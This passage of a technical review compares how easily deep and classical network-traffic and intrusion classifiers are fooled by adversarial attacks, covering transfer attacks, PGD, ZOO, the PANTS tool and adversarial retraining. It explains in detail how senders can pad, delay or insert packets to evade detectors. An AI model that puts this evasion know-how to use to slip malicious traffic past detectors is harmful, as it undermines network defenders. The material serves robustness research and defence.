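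Rajhans and Khawarev did not run a neural network on HIKARI-2021 because the white-box tests would have taken too much computing time. Valente, Osti and colleagues studied another type of encrypted traffic, DNS over HTTPS, which hides the lookups that turn site names into addresses. They adapted the ZOO attack to target detectors of data hidden in these lookups, and judged most of the leading detectors likely to be vulnerable. This supports the view that classifiers of encrypted traffic are often easy to fool, but it does not show whether deep or classical ones are more robust.

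### Deep and classical models on intrusion data

Direct comparisons with stated attack budgets are easier to find for intrusion detection, which uses similar flow statistics. Rajhans and Khawarev tested tree models and a small multilayer perceptron on UNSW-NB15, a general intrusion dataset with 43 features. The trees were far more accurate before the attack, but the perceptron had a much higher robustness index under the same maximum change of 0.30 standard deviations.

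| | Accuracy without attack | Lowest robustness index | Attack with the lowest index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.964 | 0.184 | Square Attack |
| XGBoost | 0.974 | 0.299 | Square Attack |
| Multilayer perceptron | 0.774 | 0.674 | PGD, steps of 0.10 |

The perceptron's index depended on the PGD step size. It was 0.776 with ten steps of 0.005, 0.761 with steps of 0.01, 0.724 with steps of 0.02 and 0.679 with steps of 0.05. FGSM gave 0.713, so PGD was the stronger attack only with steps of 0.05.

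Ten small steps cannot reach the edge of the largest budgets. This is a simpler explanation than the one Rajhans and Khawarev give, which is the projection that keeps PGD within its budget. A step size of 0.05 is the first in the series large enough to reach the full budget of 0.3. Setting the step size to the budget divided by the number of steps, as they advise, solves this problem.

The perceptron kept a large lead on UNSW-NB15 even when attacked with the strongest version of PGD, and the random forest was the least robust of the three models. On the phishing addresses, the random forest was the most robust, with an index of 0.793 under the Square Attack, followed by the perceptron with 0.610 under FGSM and XGBoost with 0.362 under the Square Attack.

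In *Categorical Robustness Assessment for Machine Learning based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2026), Raj, Bastian and colleagues found an even larger advantage for a neural network. They trained a random forest, a CNN and an LSTM (a type of RNN) on ACI-IoT-2023, which contains about 1.2 million flows from household and other small connected devices. Under FGSM with a budget of only 0.01 standard deviations, the forest's accuracy fell from 99.98% to about 27%, while the CNN still classified 95.5% of the flows correctly.

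Raj and colleagues report attacking the forest with altered flows computed on the CNN. The comparison therefore favours the forest, since an attack designed for the forest could have done at least as much damage. The CNN's 95.5% is also an upper limit, because FGSM takes only one step.

The paper attributes the forest's collapse to the abrupt thresholds in its trees. But abrupt thresholds alone do not make a model fragile, since they can be far from the flows they separate. Another reason may be that the features include each flow's identifier, port numbers and timestamp, all converted to numbers. If different attacks took place at different times, a forest could recognise many of them by the timestamp alone. If the timestamps have a standard deviation of one day, a change of 0.01 standard deviations is about 14 minutes, which could move a flow into the period of another attack.

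A forest that relies on the timestamp and identifier would be very accurate on the test data and very easy to fool, but neither result would show much about how well it distinguishes types of traffic. The CNN received the same features but may have relied less on fine differences in time. Retraining both models without these two features would show how much of the gap between them remains.

*Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (2026) tested a random forest, XGBoost, a CNN and a transformer for tabular data on a corrected version of CIC-IDS2017, and the two tree-based models did well. The attacks had budgets of 0.2 and 0.5, much larger than 0.01, but could change only features under the attacker's control. Whole numbers had to stay whole, no minimum could exceed the corresponding mean, and no mean could exceed the corresponding maximum.

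Under an attack that queried each tree model directly, the random forest still detected 99.8% of the altered malicious flows at the budget of 0.5, and XGBoost detected 99.3%. The researchers had expected lower detection, and they ran an exact search to check whether the attack had missed changes that would evade the trees. The search confirmed that the trees were robust within the permitted changes. The neural networks were less robust. Detection by one of them fell to 75.8% even under a weaker attack, which used altered flows computed on a substitute model.

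The restrictions on the attack probably explain much of the difference between the forest that kept 99.8% at a budget of 0.5 and the one that fell to 27% at 0.01, because a tree that relies mainly on features the attacker cannot change leaves few thresholds to cross. They may not explain all of it, since the two forests used different data. Repeating the attack on the CIC-IDS2017 models with the same data and budget, but with every feature free to change, would measure the effect of the restrictions directly.

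## Experiments in which the attacker cannot see the classifier

A customer who wants to disguise video traffic does not have the provider's classifier and usually cannot query it. One option is a transfer attack, which the customer computes on a surrogate, their own model for the same task. Another is to use general statistics about traffic to make one class look like another, without attacking any model. Both approaches have fooled classical traffic classifiers. These results are weaker evidence on whether deep classifiers are more robust than classical ones, because most of the traffic experiments computed their attacks on neural networks, and a prominent test on Tor and VPN traffic attacked only a random forest.

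### Why a change computed on one model fools another

Models that learn the same task from similar data tend to rely on the same features. *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018) illustrates this with two logistic regression models trained on different images of handwritten 3s and 7s. The models learned similar weights, so a change to an image that causes an error in one is likely to cause an error in the other.

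Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, identify three factors that determine how well an attack transfers: how sensitive the target is to its input, how closely the surrogate's gradient aligns with the target's, and how irregular the surrogate's loss is. A linear approximation shows how the first two work together. If an attacker moves an input a distance ε along the surrogate's gradient, the target's score changes by about

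ε ‖g‖₂ cos θ,

where g is the target's gradient and θ is the angle between the two gradients.

The two-feature classifier with the score 2x₁ − x₂ + 0.5 has a gradient of length 2.24. The chat flow at (0.3, 0.5) has a score of 0.6, so a white-box attacker needs an L2 change of 0.27 to bring the score to zero. An attacker whose surrogate has the gradient (1.5, −1.2) needs almost the same distance, because the cosine between the two gradients is 0.98. With a surrogate gradient of (0.5, −2), the cosine is 0.65 and the distance grows to 0.41. A surrogate with the gradient (1, 2) would be useless, because moving at right angles to the target's gradient leaves the score unchanged.

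The third factor is the surrogate's complexity. A very flexible model can have small peaks in its loss that reflect its particular training examples. An attack may stop on one of these peaks and then fail on another model, even one of the same type trained on different data. Simpler surrogates have smoother losses and usually produce attacks that transfer better. Demontis and colleagues confirmed their analysis on handwritten digits, faces and Android malware, using linear models, SVMs, random forests and neural networks.

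Transfer also depends on the type of attack. If the surrogate with the gradient (1.5, −1.2) has its boundary only 0.2 away from the chat flow, a minimal-perturbation attack stops there, and the target still classifies the flow as chat, with a score of 0.16. PGD with an L2 budget of 0.3 continues past the surrogate's boundary and lowers the target's score to −0.06. For this reason, Demontis and colleagues used attacks that maximize the surrogate's confidence in the wrong class.

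Other researchers have looked for explanations of transfer in the shape of the input space and in the data. Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, estimated that adversarial examples fill a connected region with about 25 dimensions, and that regions with more dimensions are more likely to overlap between models. This figure cannot apply to a classifier that uses five flow statistics, because its input space has only five dimensions. *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain* (2020) cites a theory that vulnerability is a property of the dataset. On this view, the data contain patterns that predict the label but are easy to alter, and models of any architecture learn them.

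### Transfer between families of classifiers

Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016), in *Transferability in Machine Learning*, tested the transfer of adversarial examples between a convolutional neural network, logistic regression, a linear SVM, a decision tree and KNN, all classifying MNIST digits. They also tested an ensemble in which the five models voted.

The first experiment measured transfer within each family, using five models of each type trained on separate sets of 10,000 images. Logistic regression was the most vulnerable, with more than 94% of the altered digits fooling the other logistic regression models. The rate was at least 49% for neural networks and generally lower for SVMs, trees and KNN.

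The order changed when the attack came from a different family.

| Target | Altered digits that the target misclassified |
|---|---|
| Decision tree | 47.20% to 89.29%, depending on the surrogate; 87.42% with logistic regression |
| Linear SVM | 91.43% with logistic regression |
| Vote of all five models | Up to 44.14%, with logistic regression |
| Neural network | 0.82% to 38.27%, depending on the surrogate |

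Papernot and colleagues report that the decision tree was the most vulnerable target and the neural network the most resistant. KNN, a classical model, also resisted transferred attacks well, so resistance was not limited to deep models.

The tree has no gradient, but it was still vulnerable because an attacker can get the direction of the attack from a logistic regression model. The attacks on the network and on logistic regression used FGSM with ε = 0.25, which can shift every pixel by a quarter of its range, enough to move many pixels across a tree's thresholds.

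Logistic regression was also a better surrogate than the neural network against every target except other neural networks. Demontis and colleagues likewise found that simple surrogates work well. Attacks computed on the tree changed the images by only about 1% on average, compared with 11.5% for most of the others, so a low transfer rate from the tree may reflect the smaller change.

Targeted attacks transfer between models less reliably than untargeted ones. *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain* reports that examples aimed at a particular wrong class often fool other models but rarely produce the intended label. This is a problem for the throttled customer, but not for a malware author facing a detector with only two classes.

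### Surrogates trained on the target's answers

An attacker who can submit inputs to a target classifier and see the resulting labels can train a surrogate to imitate it. Papernot and colleagues first submitted 100 images to the target and trained a surrogate on the labels it returned. They then used the surrogate's gradient to choose new images for the target to label, and repeated the process. A sampling method kept the total below 4,000 queries.

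| Target | Labels matched by a neural-network surrogate | Labels matched by a logistic regression surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 83% | 68% |
| Logistic regression | 83% | 79% |
| Linear SVM | 77% | 79% |
| KNN | 82% | 71% |
| Decision tree | 49% | 42% |

The decision tree was by far the hardest model to imitate, but the easiest to fool with attacks computed on other models. Those models were trained on the full training set, not on the tree's predictions. An attack can therefore succeed without a faithful copy of the target, as long as it moves the input in a direction that leads the target to misclassify it.

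Papernot and colleagues also attacked digit classifiers that they had trained using commercial services from Amazon and Google. With 800 queries and a logistic regression surrogate, they caused misclassification rates of 96.19% on Amazon's classifier and 88.94% on Google's. Amazon's service also used logistic regression, which probably helped. With a neural-network surrogate and the same number of queries, the rate on Amazon's classifier was 87.44%.

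Unlike services that return a label for each input, an operator's traffic classifier usually doesn't return its labels to the sender. An outsider is therefore more likely to have to train a surrogate on similar traffic from another source.

### Transfer on intrusion data

In *Adversarial Examples for Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, Sheatsley, Papernot and colleagues from McDaniel's group repeated the cross-family test on network data. They trained five multilayer perceptrons on separate parts of NSL-KDD and another five on separate parts of UNSW-NB15. They altered malicious flows so that one perceptron labelled them benign, then tested the flows on the other four trained on the same dataset and on four other types of classifier. Neither dataset consists of encrypted traffic.

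The first attack, the adaptive JSMA, changes the most influential features one at a time, within protocol constraints, and stops as soon as the label changes. In one run on NSL-KDD, it changed an average of about four features. The second attack identifies the features that the first alters most often and changes them in the same way for every flow. It changed six features on NSL-KDD and nine on UNSW-NB15.

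The table gives the average transfer rate over the five perceptrons used as surrogates.

| Target | NSL-KDD, adaptive attack | NSL-KDD, fixed changes | UNSW-NB15, adaptive attack | UNSW-NB15, fixed changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another perceptron | 68% | 100% | 79% | 96% |
| Logistic regression | 36% | 81% | 65% | 86% |
| SVM | 43% | 86% | 67% | 99% |
| Decision tree | 33% | 27% | 17% | 23% |
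| KNN | 25% | 38% | 38% | 42% |

Other perceptrons were the easiest targets in three of the four columns, and the decision tree and KNN were the hardest in all four. But every attack was computed on a perceptron, and a second perceptron trained on similar data is likely to have a similar gradient, so these results don't establish that the two classical models are more robust than deep ones. A fair test would also compute attacks on trees and KNN and apply them to the perceptrons.

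The fixed changes transferred better than the adaptive attack to every target except the decision tree on NSL-KDD. Sheatsley and colleagues suggest that the adaptive attack stops too close to the surrogate's boundary to cross the boundaries of other models. Demontis and colleagues describe the same weakness in minimal-perturbation attacks.

The decision tree's position is the reverse of what Papernot and colleagues found on digits. The difference in data cannot fully explain this, because when Sheatsley and colleagues ran the adaptive attack on MNIST digits, it transferred to the tree 17% of the time, compared with about 22% for logistic regression and the SVM. The difference between the attacks may be responsible. FGSM changes nearly every pixel, including the few that a tree tests on the way to a leaf. The adaptive attack changes only the features that matter most to a neural network, and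 the tree may never test them. KNN resisted well in both studies, and only 4% of the digits transferred to it in the later one.

Results for SVMs have been even less consistent. An SVM with a radial basis function kernel did best in Kantchelian and colleagues' digit experiments, but the SVM was the easiest of the four non-neural targets to fool on both intrusion datasets. Papernot and colleagues fooled a linear SVM, whose decision boundary has the same shape as logistic regression's, with 91.43% of the digits. An SVM's robustness to transferred attacks may therefore depend more on its kernel than on its being an SVM.

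The target models may have misclassified some of the transferred flows even without the attack. In the same NSL-KDD run, the perceptron labelled 2,532 of 6,416 malicious flows as benign before any alteration, so the researchers attacked only the remaining 3,884. Some of the target models would probably have labelled part of those 3,884 flows benign anyway, and the transfer rates do not subtract such errors. Running the unaltered flows through each target would show how much of its rate is due to the attack.

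The features that the attack changed lend some support to the idea that vulnerability comes from the dataset. In nearly all the altered NSL-KDD flows, the attack changed the service to IRC, an old chat system, and increased a count of file accesses. Both values are much more common among the dataset's benign flows. Any classifier can learn this pattern, which may reflect how the researchers collected the traffic more than what an attack looks like.

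### Encrypted DNS and a five-tree forest

Elizalde, AlSabeh and colleagues tested transfer on encrypted traffic in *Evaluating White-Box Adversarial Attacks on Encrypted DGA and DNS Tunneling Detection*. Their classifiers examine DNS over HTTPS, which encrypts lookups of site names. Malware can use these lookups to find its control server among many automatically generated names, or to carry stolen data in a hidden tunnel. The classifiers distinguish these two malicious uses from benign lookups and ordinary web traffic.

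The researchers computed 16 features from the first 16 packets of each flow, including packet sizes, byte counts and the number of changes in direction. The balanced dataset had about 200,000 flows per class, and they used 70% of it for training. The surrogate was a multilayer perceptron with hidden layers of 64 and 32 neurons, and the target was a random forest with five trees. Both models used the same features, and each attack aimed to get malicious flows classified as a chosen benign class.

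| Intended label | PGD on the perceptron, ε = 0.3 | Best transfer to the forest |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web traffic | 99.9% | About 80% |
| Benign DNS over HTTPS | 92.3% | About 30% to 35% |

PGD transferred more successfully than FGSM. Even on the perceptron itself, a larger FGSM budget did not always produce more misclassifications. Testing with FGSM alone would have made both classifiers seem considerably more robust than they were.

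Elizalde and colleagues interpret the lower transfer rates as a sign that the forest is more robust. The experiment cannot establish this, because PGD followed the perceptron's gradient instead of searching for changes that would cross the forest's thresholds. The 80% success rate already shows that the forest is fragile under this attack, and it is a lower bound on how often an attacker with the same freedom could make malicious flows pass as web traffic.

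None of the altered flows satisfied all the consistency rules that the researchers had defined, so they may not have been possible in real traffic. The most common fault was that the client's and server's packet counts did not add up to 16. The researchers therefore tried a second method, which uses a neural network to compress each flow into 16 numbers, alters those numbers and reconstructs a flow from them. This lowered the average number of broken rules under PGD from about five to between three and four. PGD's success on the perceptron also fell, to 52.5% for benign lookups and 20.7% for web traffic. The 80% transfer rate comes from the first, unrestricted method, so it may overstate what a sender could achieve.

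### Disguising Tor and VPN traffic

An attacker without a surrogate can still use the statistics of the traffic. *Darknet Traffic Classification and Adversarial Attacks* (Rust-Nguyen and Stamp, 2022) uses this approach on CIC-Darknet2020, which combines the ISCX VPN data with a similar collection of Tor traffic. The dataset contains 158,659 samples from eight types of application, recorded with and without Tor or a VPN.

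They first compared four classifiers without an attack. The SVM used a radial basis function kernel. The CNN received the 72 features as a small greyscale image padded with zeros. The fourth came from an AC-GAN, a pair of neural networks in which one generates artificial examples and the other learns to detect them and to assign class labels. The table shows the best F1 score of each.

| Task | SVM | Random forest | CNN | AC-GAN |
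|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tor, VPN or neither | 0.993 | 0.998 | 0.998 | 0.987 |
| Type of application | 0.848 | 0.922 | 0.888 | 0.759 |

The random forest was the best classifier of applications, so the researchers chose it for the attack. For each feature, they compared how often each range of values occurred in the original class and in the class they wanted to imitate, then replaced values typical of the first with values typical of the second. In their example, one feature of a chat flow rises from 0.178 to 0.588 on a scale from 0 to 1. The method has no perturbation budget, and this change is much larger than those in most gradient-based experiments.

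| Original class | Class to imitate | Forest's accuracy on the class before | After the disguise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audio streaming | Peer-to-peer file sharing | 90.7% | 10.0% |
| Chat | Email | 84.6% | 0.6% |
| Email | Voice calls | 82.1% | 0% |

The forest's overall accuracy fell less, from 92.3% to between 80.8% and 88.7%, because each test disguised only one class. The forest often mislabeled the disguised traffic as a class other than the one intended. It mostly classified the disguised audio as video streaming and the disguised email as chat.

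Rust-Nguyen and Stamp did not apply the disguise to the CNN, the AC-GAN or the SVM, and they suggest testing other classifiers in future work. The forest was the most accurate on unaltered application traffic and a large disguise could defeat it, but their results do not show whether a deep model would have withstood the same disguise better. Usama and colleagues attacked both an SVM and a neural network on Tor traffic, and the SVM withstood the attack much better on chat.

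The features also make the result hard to apply to real senders. The researchers included parts of the source and destination IP addresses because these improved accuracy in early tests, and the disguise altered all the features, including these. A forest that relies on addresses can fail when they change, even if the pattern of packets would still reveal the application. A sender has much less control over these addresses than the experiment assumes.

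Retraining the forest with disguised flows at a level of 20% almost completely removed the effect. The forest then correctly classified more than 99% of the disguised test flows from each of the three classes, which was better than its accuracy on the original flows. The disguise changed every feature separately, so it probably created combinations of values that never occur in ordinary traffic and are easy to recognise once the forest has seen them. At a level of 2%, accuracy on disguised flows was 95.8% for audio and 92.1% for chat, but only 12.0% for email.

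### Generic disturbance compared with optimised attacks

A transfer attack usually has more effect than random noise and less than a white-box attack. Suppose a linear classifier has 23 features, each with a weight of 1.5 or −1.5, and an attacker can move each feature by 0.1 in either direction. Each move lowers the score by 0.15 if it is in the right direction and raises it by 0.15 otherwise.

| How the attacker chooses the directions | Right directions | Fall in the score |
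|---|---|---|
| At random | 11 or 12 on average | About 0 on average |
| From a surrogate | 19, for example | 2.25 |
| From the classifier itself | 23 | 3.45 |

For a flow with a score of 2, fewer than one in 700 random disturbances would change the classifier's answer, while both the transfer attack and the white-box attack would succeed. A flow with a score of 3 would withstand the transfer attack but not the white-box attack. All these attacks have the same L∞ budget. Tests with random disturbance therefore measure tolerance of ordinary network variation, which is useful to an operator, but they give little evidence of robustness against an adversary who can optimise.

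The disguise used by Rust-Nguyen and Stamp falls between random noise and an optimised attack, because it draws on the differences between classes but does not search for the smallest change that would make the random forest misclassify. Its success shows that changes of that size can fool the classifier. Failure would not have shown that the classifier was robust, since a smaller optimised change might still have worked.

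Transfer attacks can rank the robustness of two classifiers in the wrong order. Suppose classifiers A and B both have 23 weights of the same size as before, and A gives a flow a score of 2 while B gives it 1.2. The surrogate predicts the right direction for 19 of A's features but only 15 of B's. The attack lowers A's score by 2.25, which changes its prediction, but lowers B's by only 1.05, which does not, so B appears more robust. B is actually less robust, because a white-box attacker would need a budget of about 0.058 to fool A but only about 0.035 to fool B.

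This could explain why attacks computed on perceptrons fooled other perceptrons more often than they fooled trees or KNN. Researchers could test this by computing attacks on several kinds of surrogate and comparing the results with those of an attack suited to each target.

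## Experiments in which the altered traffic must be sendable

Most of the attacks described so far changed a classifier's input values with no check that real traffic could have those values. Elizalde and colleagues did check, and none of their altered flows satisfied all the consistency rules. Requiring the altered traffic to be sendable excludes many of the changes that PGD or ZOO would make.

*Robustifying ML-powered Network Classifiers with PANTS* (Jin and Apostolaki, 2024) is the main recent test of deep and classical classifiers in which the altered traffic had to be sendable. When the attacker controlled one end of the connection and the task was to identify mobile applications, a random forest was harder to fool than three neural networks. This advantage is uncertain because the attack was less suited to forests. The attacker's position, and whether the attacker could see later packets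 in advance, affected success rates at least as much as the type of classifier did.

### What a sender can and cannot change

A sender can pad a packet with extra bytes, delay it, split it into several smaller packets, or add dummy packets that the receiver discards. It cannot transmit data before the application has produced it, or alter the packets that the other side sends. It also cannot shrink packets freely, because the data still has to arrive, so splitting a 1,400-byte packet in two raises the packet count. Padding is limited because most networks carry packets of at most about 1,500 bytes.

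Sadeghzadeh and colleagues point out that attackers also lack information, because two parties produce a flow and neither knows in advance what the other will send. In chat, email and voice calls, even the sender's own software cannot predict what it will send next, because that depends on what the user types or says.

The changes an attacker can make also depend on the attacker's position. Someone who controls a router between the sender and receiver can delay packets, but cannot rewrite encrypted ones without the receiver detecting the change.

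Timing features are also tied to one another. In every flow,

mean gap ≤ maximum gap ≤ duration,

and the duration equals the mean gap multiplied by the number of gaps. These limits apply to all five timing features that Maarouf and colleagues used. The table shows how a sender's options affect an invented flow of four packets, sent at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6 seconds.

| Change | Gaps (seconds) | Duration | Mean gap | Maximum gap |
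|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1, 0.1, 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Delay the last packet by 0.3 seconds | 0.1, 0.1, 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Delay the third packet by 0.1 seconds | 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Add a dummy packet halfway through the longest gap | 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.15 | 0.2 |
| Pad any packet | 0.1, 0.1, 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.4 |

None of these changes shortens the flow, and the only one that raises the mean gap also raises the duration. Padding affects none of the three features, so an attacker who could only pad packets could not influence the classifiers that Maarouf and colleagues tested.

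### How linked features can block an attack

These links can make an adversarial example impossible to send, as the linear classifier f(x) = 2x₁ − x₂ + 0.5 shows. Let x₁ now be a flow's standardised duration and x₂ its standardised mean gap. The chat flow at (0.3, 0.5) has a score of 0.6, and FGSM changes its label by lowering x₁ and raising x₂ by slightly more than 0.2 each. But a flow with a shorter duration and a longer mean gap must have fewer packets, so a sender who can only delay or add packets cannot produce it.

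Delaying packets raises both features. Suppose the flow has six gaps, and the standard deviations are 4 seconds for the mean gap and 40 seconds for the duration. Adding 4d seconds to every gap raises x₂ by d. The duration grows by 24d seconds, which raises x₁ by 0.6d. The score becomes

f = 2(0.3 + 0.6d) − (0.5 + d) + 0.5 = 0.6 + 0.2d.

The score rises with the delay, so no delay can change the class. Dummy packets inside the flow do not help either, because they lower the mean gap, which also raises the score.

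In a dataset with more very long flows, the standard deviation of the duration might be 120 seconds. The same delay would then raise x₁ by only 0.2d, and the score would be 0.6 − 0.6d. The label would change once d exceeds 1, which means the sender has added more than 24 seconds in total. An L2 change of 0.27 in feature space is enough to change the label.

The links between features may make one class of traffic harder to disguise and another easier. With the first pair of standard deviations, a streaming flow that has six gaps and a score of −0.1 is classified as "chat" once d exceeds 0.5, so 12 seconds of delay are enough. The throttled customer, who wants to disguise video, would therefore find this classifier easier to evade than someone who wants to disguise a chat.

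### How PANTS finds packet sequences

PANTS, the tool that Jin and Apostolaki built, combines an attack from the machine-learning literature with a constraint solver. The solver is a program that takes a set of logical and arithmetic conditions and determines whether they can all hold at once. If they can, it returns values that satisfy them. PANTS needs full access to the classifier and works in five stages:

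1. Compute the flow's features and use PGD or ZOO to find feature values that the classifier would mislabel.
2. Rank these target values by how much each contributes to the wrong label.
3. Give the solver the most important target, together with rules about what the attacker may do and what networks allow.
4. If the solver finds a packet sequence, add the next target. If it finds none, drop the latest target and try the next one.
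5. Run the classifier on the sequences found and keep those that it mislabels.

For example, three packets in an invented flow might follow their predecessors after 0.1, 0.3 and 0.1 seconds. The attacker sends the first and third packets, and the other side sends the second. If the attacker delays its two packets by a and b seconds, and the total added delay may not exceed 20% of the original 0.5 seconds, then a ≥ 0, b ≥ 0 and a + b ≤ 0.1.

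Suppose PGD produces a target mean gap of 0.2 seconds and a target maximum gap of 0.25 seconds. The mean requires (0.5 + a + b) / 3 = 0.2, which the attacker can achieve by adding a total delay of 0.1 seconds. The maximum is impossible because the other side's packet already has a gap of 0.3 seconds. PANTS drops the maximum target, keeps the mean target, and tests whether the classifier still gives a wrong answer.

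PANTS can drop targets but not rules, so the assumed attacker could send every sequence it returns. If it finds no sequence, the flow may still be vulnerable, because the solver only works towards targets that PGD or ZOO produced, and different targets might have led to a sequence that fools the classifier. PANTS's success rates are therefore lower bounds on the share of flows that an attacker with the same powers could disguise.

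### The order of the four models

Jin and Apostolaki tested four models on three tasks.

| Task | Data | Possible answers | Accuracy without attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| VPN detection | 8,577 flows from ISCX | VPN or not | 89.0% to 94.0% |
| Application identification | 7,134 flows from UTMobileNetTraffic2021 | 18 mobile applications | 76.7% to 82.1% |
| Video-conference quality | 37,274 samples from Google Meet, Microsoft Teams and Cisco Webex | 11 resolutions | 78.2% to 82.2% |

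The random forest and the multilayer perceptron received flow statistics, while the CNN and the transformer received the sizes, directions and inter-arrival times of the first 400 packets. The forest can therefore be compared directly with the perceptron, but any difference between the forest and the other two networks may come from the input rather than the model.

The attacker at the end host controlled packets in one direction and could delay them by up to 20% of the flow's duration in total, insert up to 20 packets, and pad up to 20% of the existing ones. The on-path attacker could only delay packets in one direction, with the same limit on total delay. Either attacker succeeded if the classifier gave any wrong answer.

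The table shows the results for application identification with the attacker at the end host. The number given for the forest is the highest value consistent with the charts.

| Model | Input | Success rate of PANTS |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest | Flow statistics | Below 80% |
| Multilayer perceptron | Flow statistics | 81.12% |
| CNN | Packet series | 94.25% |
| Transformer | Packet series | 99.80% |

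The forest was the hardest to fool, but all four models were fragile. Maarouf and colleagues found the opposite order under PGD and ZOO on their complete datasets, where the deep models did better.

The comparison with the perceptron may make the forest look more robust than it is. Jin and Apostolaki name ZOO as the method for models such as forests, but ZOO missed most of a tree model's errors in tests by Rajhans and Khawarev. PANTS may therefore have started from poor targets when attacking the forest. A search designed for trees, such as the mixed-integer program of Kantchelian and colleagues, could supply better ones. If the attack's success rate on the forest then rose above 81%, the forest would lose its lead over the perceptron.

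The high rates for the CNN and the transformer may also be partly due to their input, because packet series are easy to attack. When a classifier takes packet series, the attacker can often change the packet sizes and gaps directly. When it takes flow statistics, the solver has to find packets that together produce a given mean or maximum, and it may fail. Training a transformer on the same statistics as the forest would show how much of the difference comes from the input, and training a forest on the packet series would show whether that input makes trees vulnerable too.

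Jin and Apostolaki define the success rate as a share of all original samples. No model classified more than 82.1% of the unaltered application flows correctly, so a success rate of 99.80% would have to include some flows that were misclassified before the attack. If such flows count as successes, a model that makes more errors before the attack also appears less robust. Testing only flows that all four models classify correctly would remove this effect.

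Random variation in the attack is a smaller concern, because the gaps between the three networks are much larger than the variation between runs. Over repeated runs, the success rate of PANTS had an average standard deviation of 0.77, and on the transformer the rate ranged only from 99.75% to 100%.

### Attackers with less access or a different position

Jin and Apostolaki also ran two earlier attacks with the same limits on what the attacker could change. Amoeba, a black-box attack, uses reinforcement learning to train an agent that alters packets one after another, and the agent learns from the classifier's outputs. BAP trains a neural network to generate changes to individual packets. This training requires the classifier's gradient, so the researchers could apply BAP only to the CNN and the transformer.

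| Attack | Access to the classifier | Median success rate over the tests | Success rate on the transformer, application task |
|---|---|---|---|
| PANTS | White-box | 35.31% | 99.75% to 100% |
| Amoeba | Black-box | 19.57% | 76.15% to 93.45% |
| BAP | White-box | 10.31% | 43.89% to 54.25% |

On application traffic, the transformer was therefore vulnerable even to an attacker with no access to its internals. Amoeba's results varied widely between runs because reinforcement learning is unstable, so a single run could have made the transformer look much more or less robust than it was.

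The median for PANTS is much lower than its rates on application traffic because the median includes the on-path attacker. In the charts for that attacker, the success rate stays below 40% on application identification and below 30% on VPN detection for every model. For the transformer on application traffic, moving the attacker from the end host to the path lowered the success rate by at least about 60 percentage points, more than the differences between the four models at the end host.

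Delay alone is evidently much weaker than delay combined with padding and dummy packets. The invented four-packet flow suggests one reason, which is that delay can only lengthen the flow or shift time from one gap to another, while a dummy packet can split a long gap and so lower the flow's mean and maximum gap.

In a summary for Princeton's AI blog, Jin and Apostolaki describe research-grade classifiers as 70.33% vulnerable. That is about twice the median for both attackers, so it presumably refers to the stronger one. Such a general figure means little unless the attacker's position is stated.

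In the VPN task, the features for the forest and the perceptron are inter-arrival times, active and idle periods, and packets and bytes per second. Padding a packet changes only the bytes per second, so an end host has to delay packets or add new ones to alter the others. The features in the application task also include packet lengths, which makes padding more useful. An operator's choice of features can thus determine which changes to the traffic are useful to a sender.

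The rules on delay are also too loose for some traffic. Jin and Apostolaki limited delay to preserve a flow's purpose, but their 20% limit would let a ten-minute voice call fall two minutes behind, which would make it useless. Some altered flows may therefore satisfy the rules and still fail as voice calls. PANTS accepts other rules, and a fixed limit on each packet's total delay, such as 0.2 seconds, would suit voice calls better, though it would probably lower the measured success rates.

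### Retraining with sendable examples

Jin and Apostolaki tried standard adversarial training, replacing the networks' training inputs with versions altered by PGD. The networks became harder to fool but less accurate on unaltered traffic. Jin and Apostolaki attribute the lost accuracy partly to inputs that no sender could produce, since a network that learns to classify impossible flows may do worse on real ones.

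Their alternative keeps the original flows in the training data. After normal training, they run PANTS on the classifier, add the altered flows to the data, retrain and repeat. They used up to five rounds against the end-host attacker and three against the on-path attacker. This also works for a random forest because it doesn't change the training algorithm.

They then attacked the retrained models. The table compares retraining on flows from PANTS with retraining on flows from Amoeba, and gives the average improvement in robustness.

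| Attack after retraining | Retrained on flows from PANTS | Retrained on flows from Amoeba |
|---|---|---|
| PANTS | 57.65% | 20.89% |
| Amoeba | 49.98% | 36.89% |
| BAP | 50.52% | 7.50% |
| Mean of the three | 52.72% | 21.76% |

The improvement is presumably the relative fall in the attack's success rate. If so, a 57.65% improvement would cut a success rate of 80% to about 34%, which is a large gain but still leaves about a third of the flows open to the attack.

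Retraining on flows from PANTS protected against Amoeba better than retraining on Amoeba's own flows did. Jin and Apostolaki suggest that Amoeba exploits one weakness repeatedly instead of searching for new ones, so the classifier improves less from training on its flows. PGD examples computed without regard to realizability gave no useful protection in the same retraining cycle.

More data alone did not explain the gain. For the application task, NetShare, a neural network that generates realistic artificial traffic, supplied as many additional flows as PANTS. These flows were 92% less effective than those from PANTS at making the forest and the CNN robust, and 99% less effective for the transformer. They did not make the perceptron more robust.

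The protection also worked against attackers that were not part of the training. One of them could delay, pad and add twice as much as the original end-host attacker and could also split packets. Against this attacker, the retrained perceptron was 72% more robust than the original.

Jin and Apostolaki conclude that their method does not sacrifice accuracy, which is roughly right. The lowest accuracy among the models fell from 76.7% to 74.0% on applications and from 89.0% to 86.0% on VPN detection, while the highest hardly changed. The method may therefore have reduced some models' accuracy on ordinary traffic by up to three percentage points.

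These averages combine the forest with the networks, and the BAP row covers only the CNN and the transformer. The results show that both types of classifier can benefit from retraining, but not which type benefits more. Unlike a formal guarantee, they do not rule out that stronger attacks could succeed.

### Changes computed in advance

PANTS solves a new problem for each flow and needs the whole flow before it can start. Sadeghzadeh and colleagues avoided this with universal perturbations. An attacker computes one on recorded traffic of a class and inserts it into new traffic of that class while sending it, without waiting for later packets.

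To compute a universal perturbation ξ, they inserted its current values into a batch of recorded flows or packets and measured the classifier's loss J. They then updated only the inserted values:

ξ ← Clip(ξ + η ∇J(ξ)).

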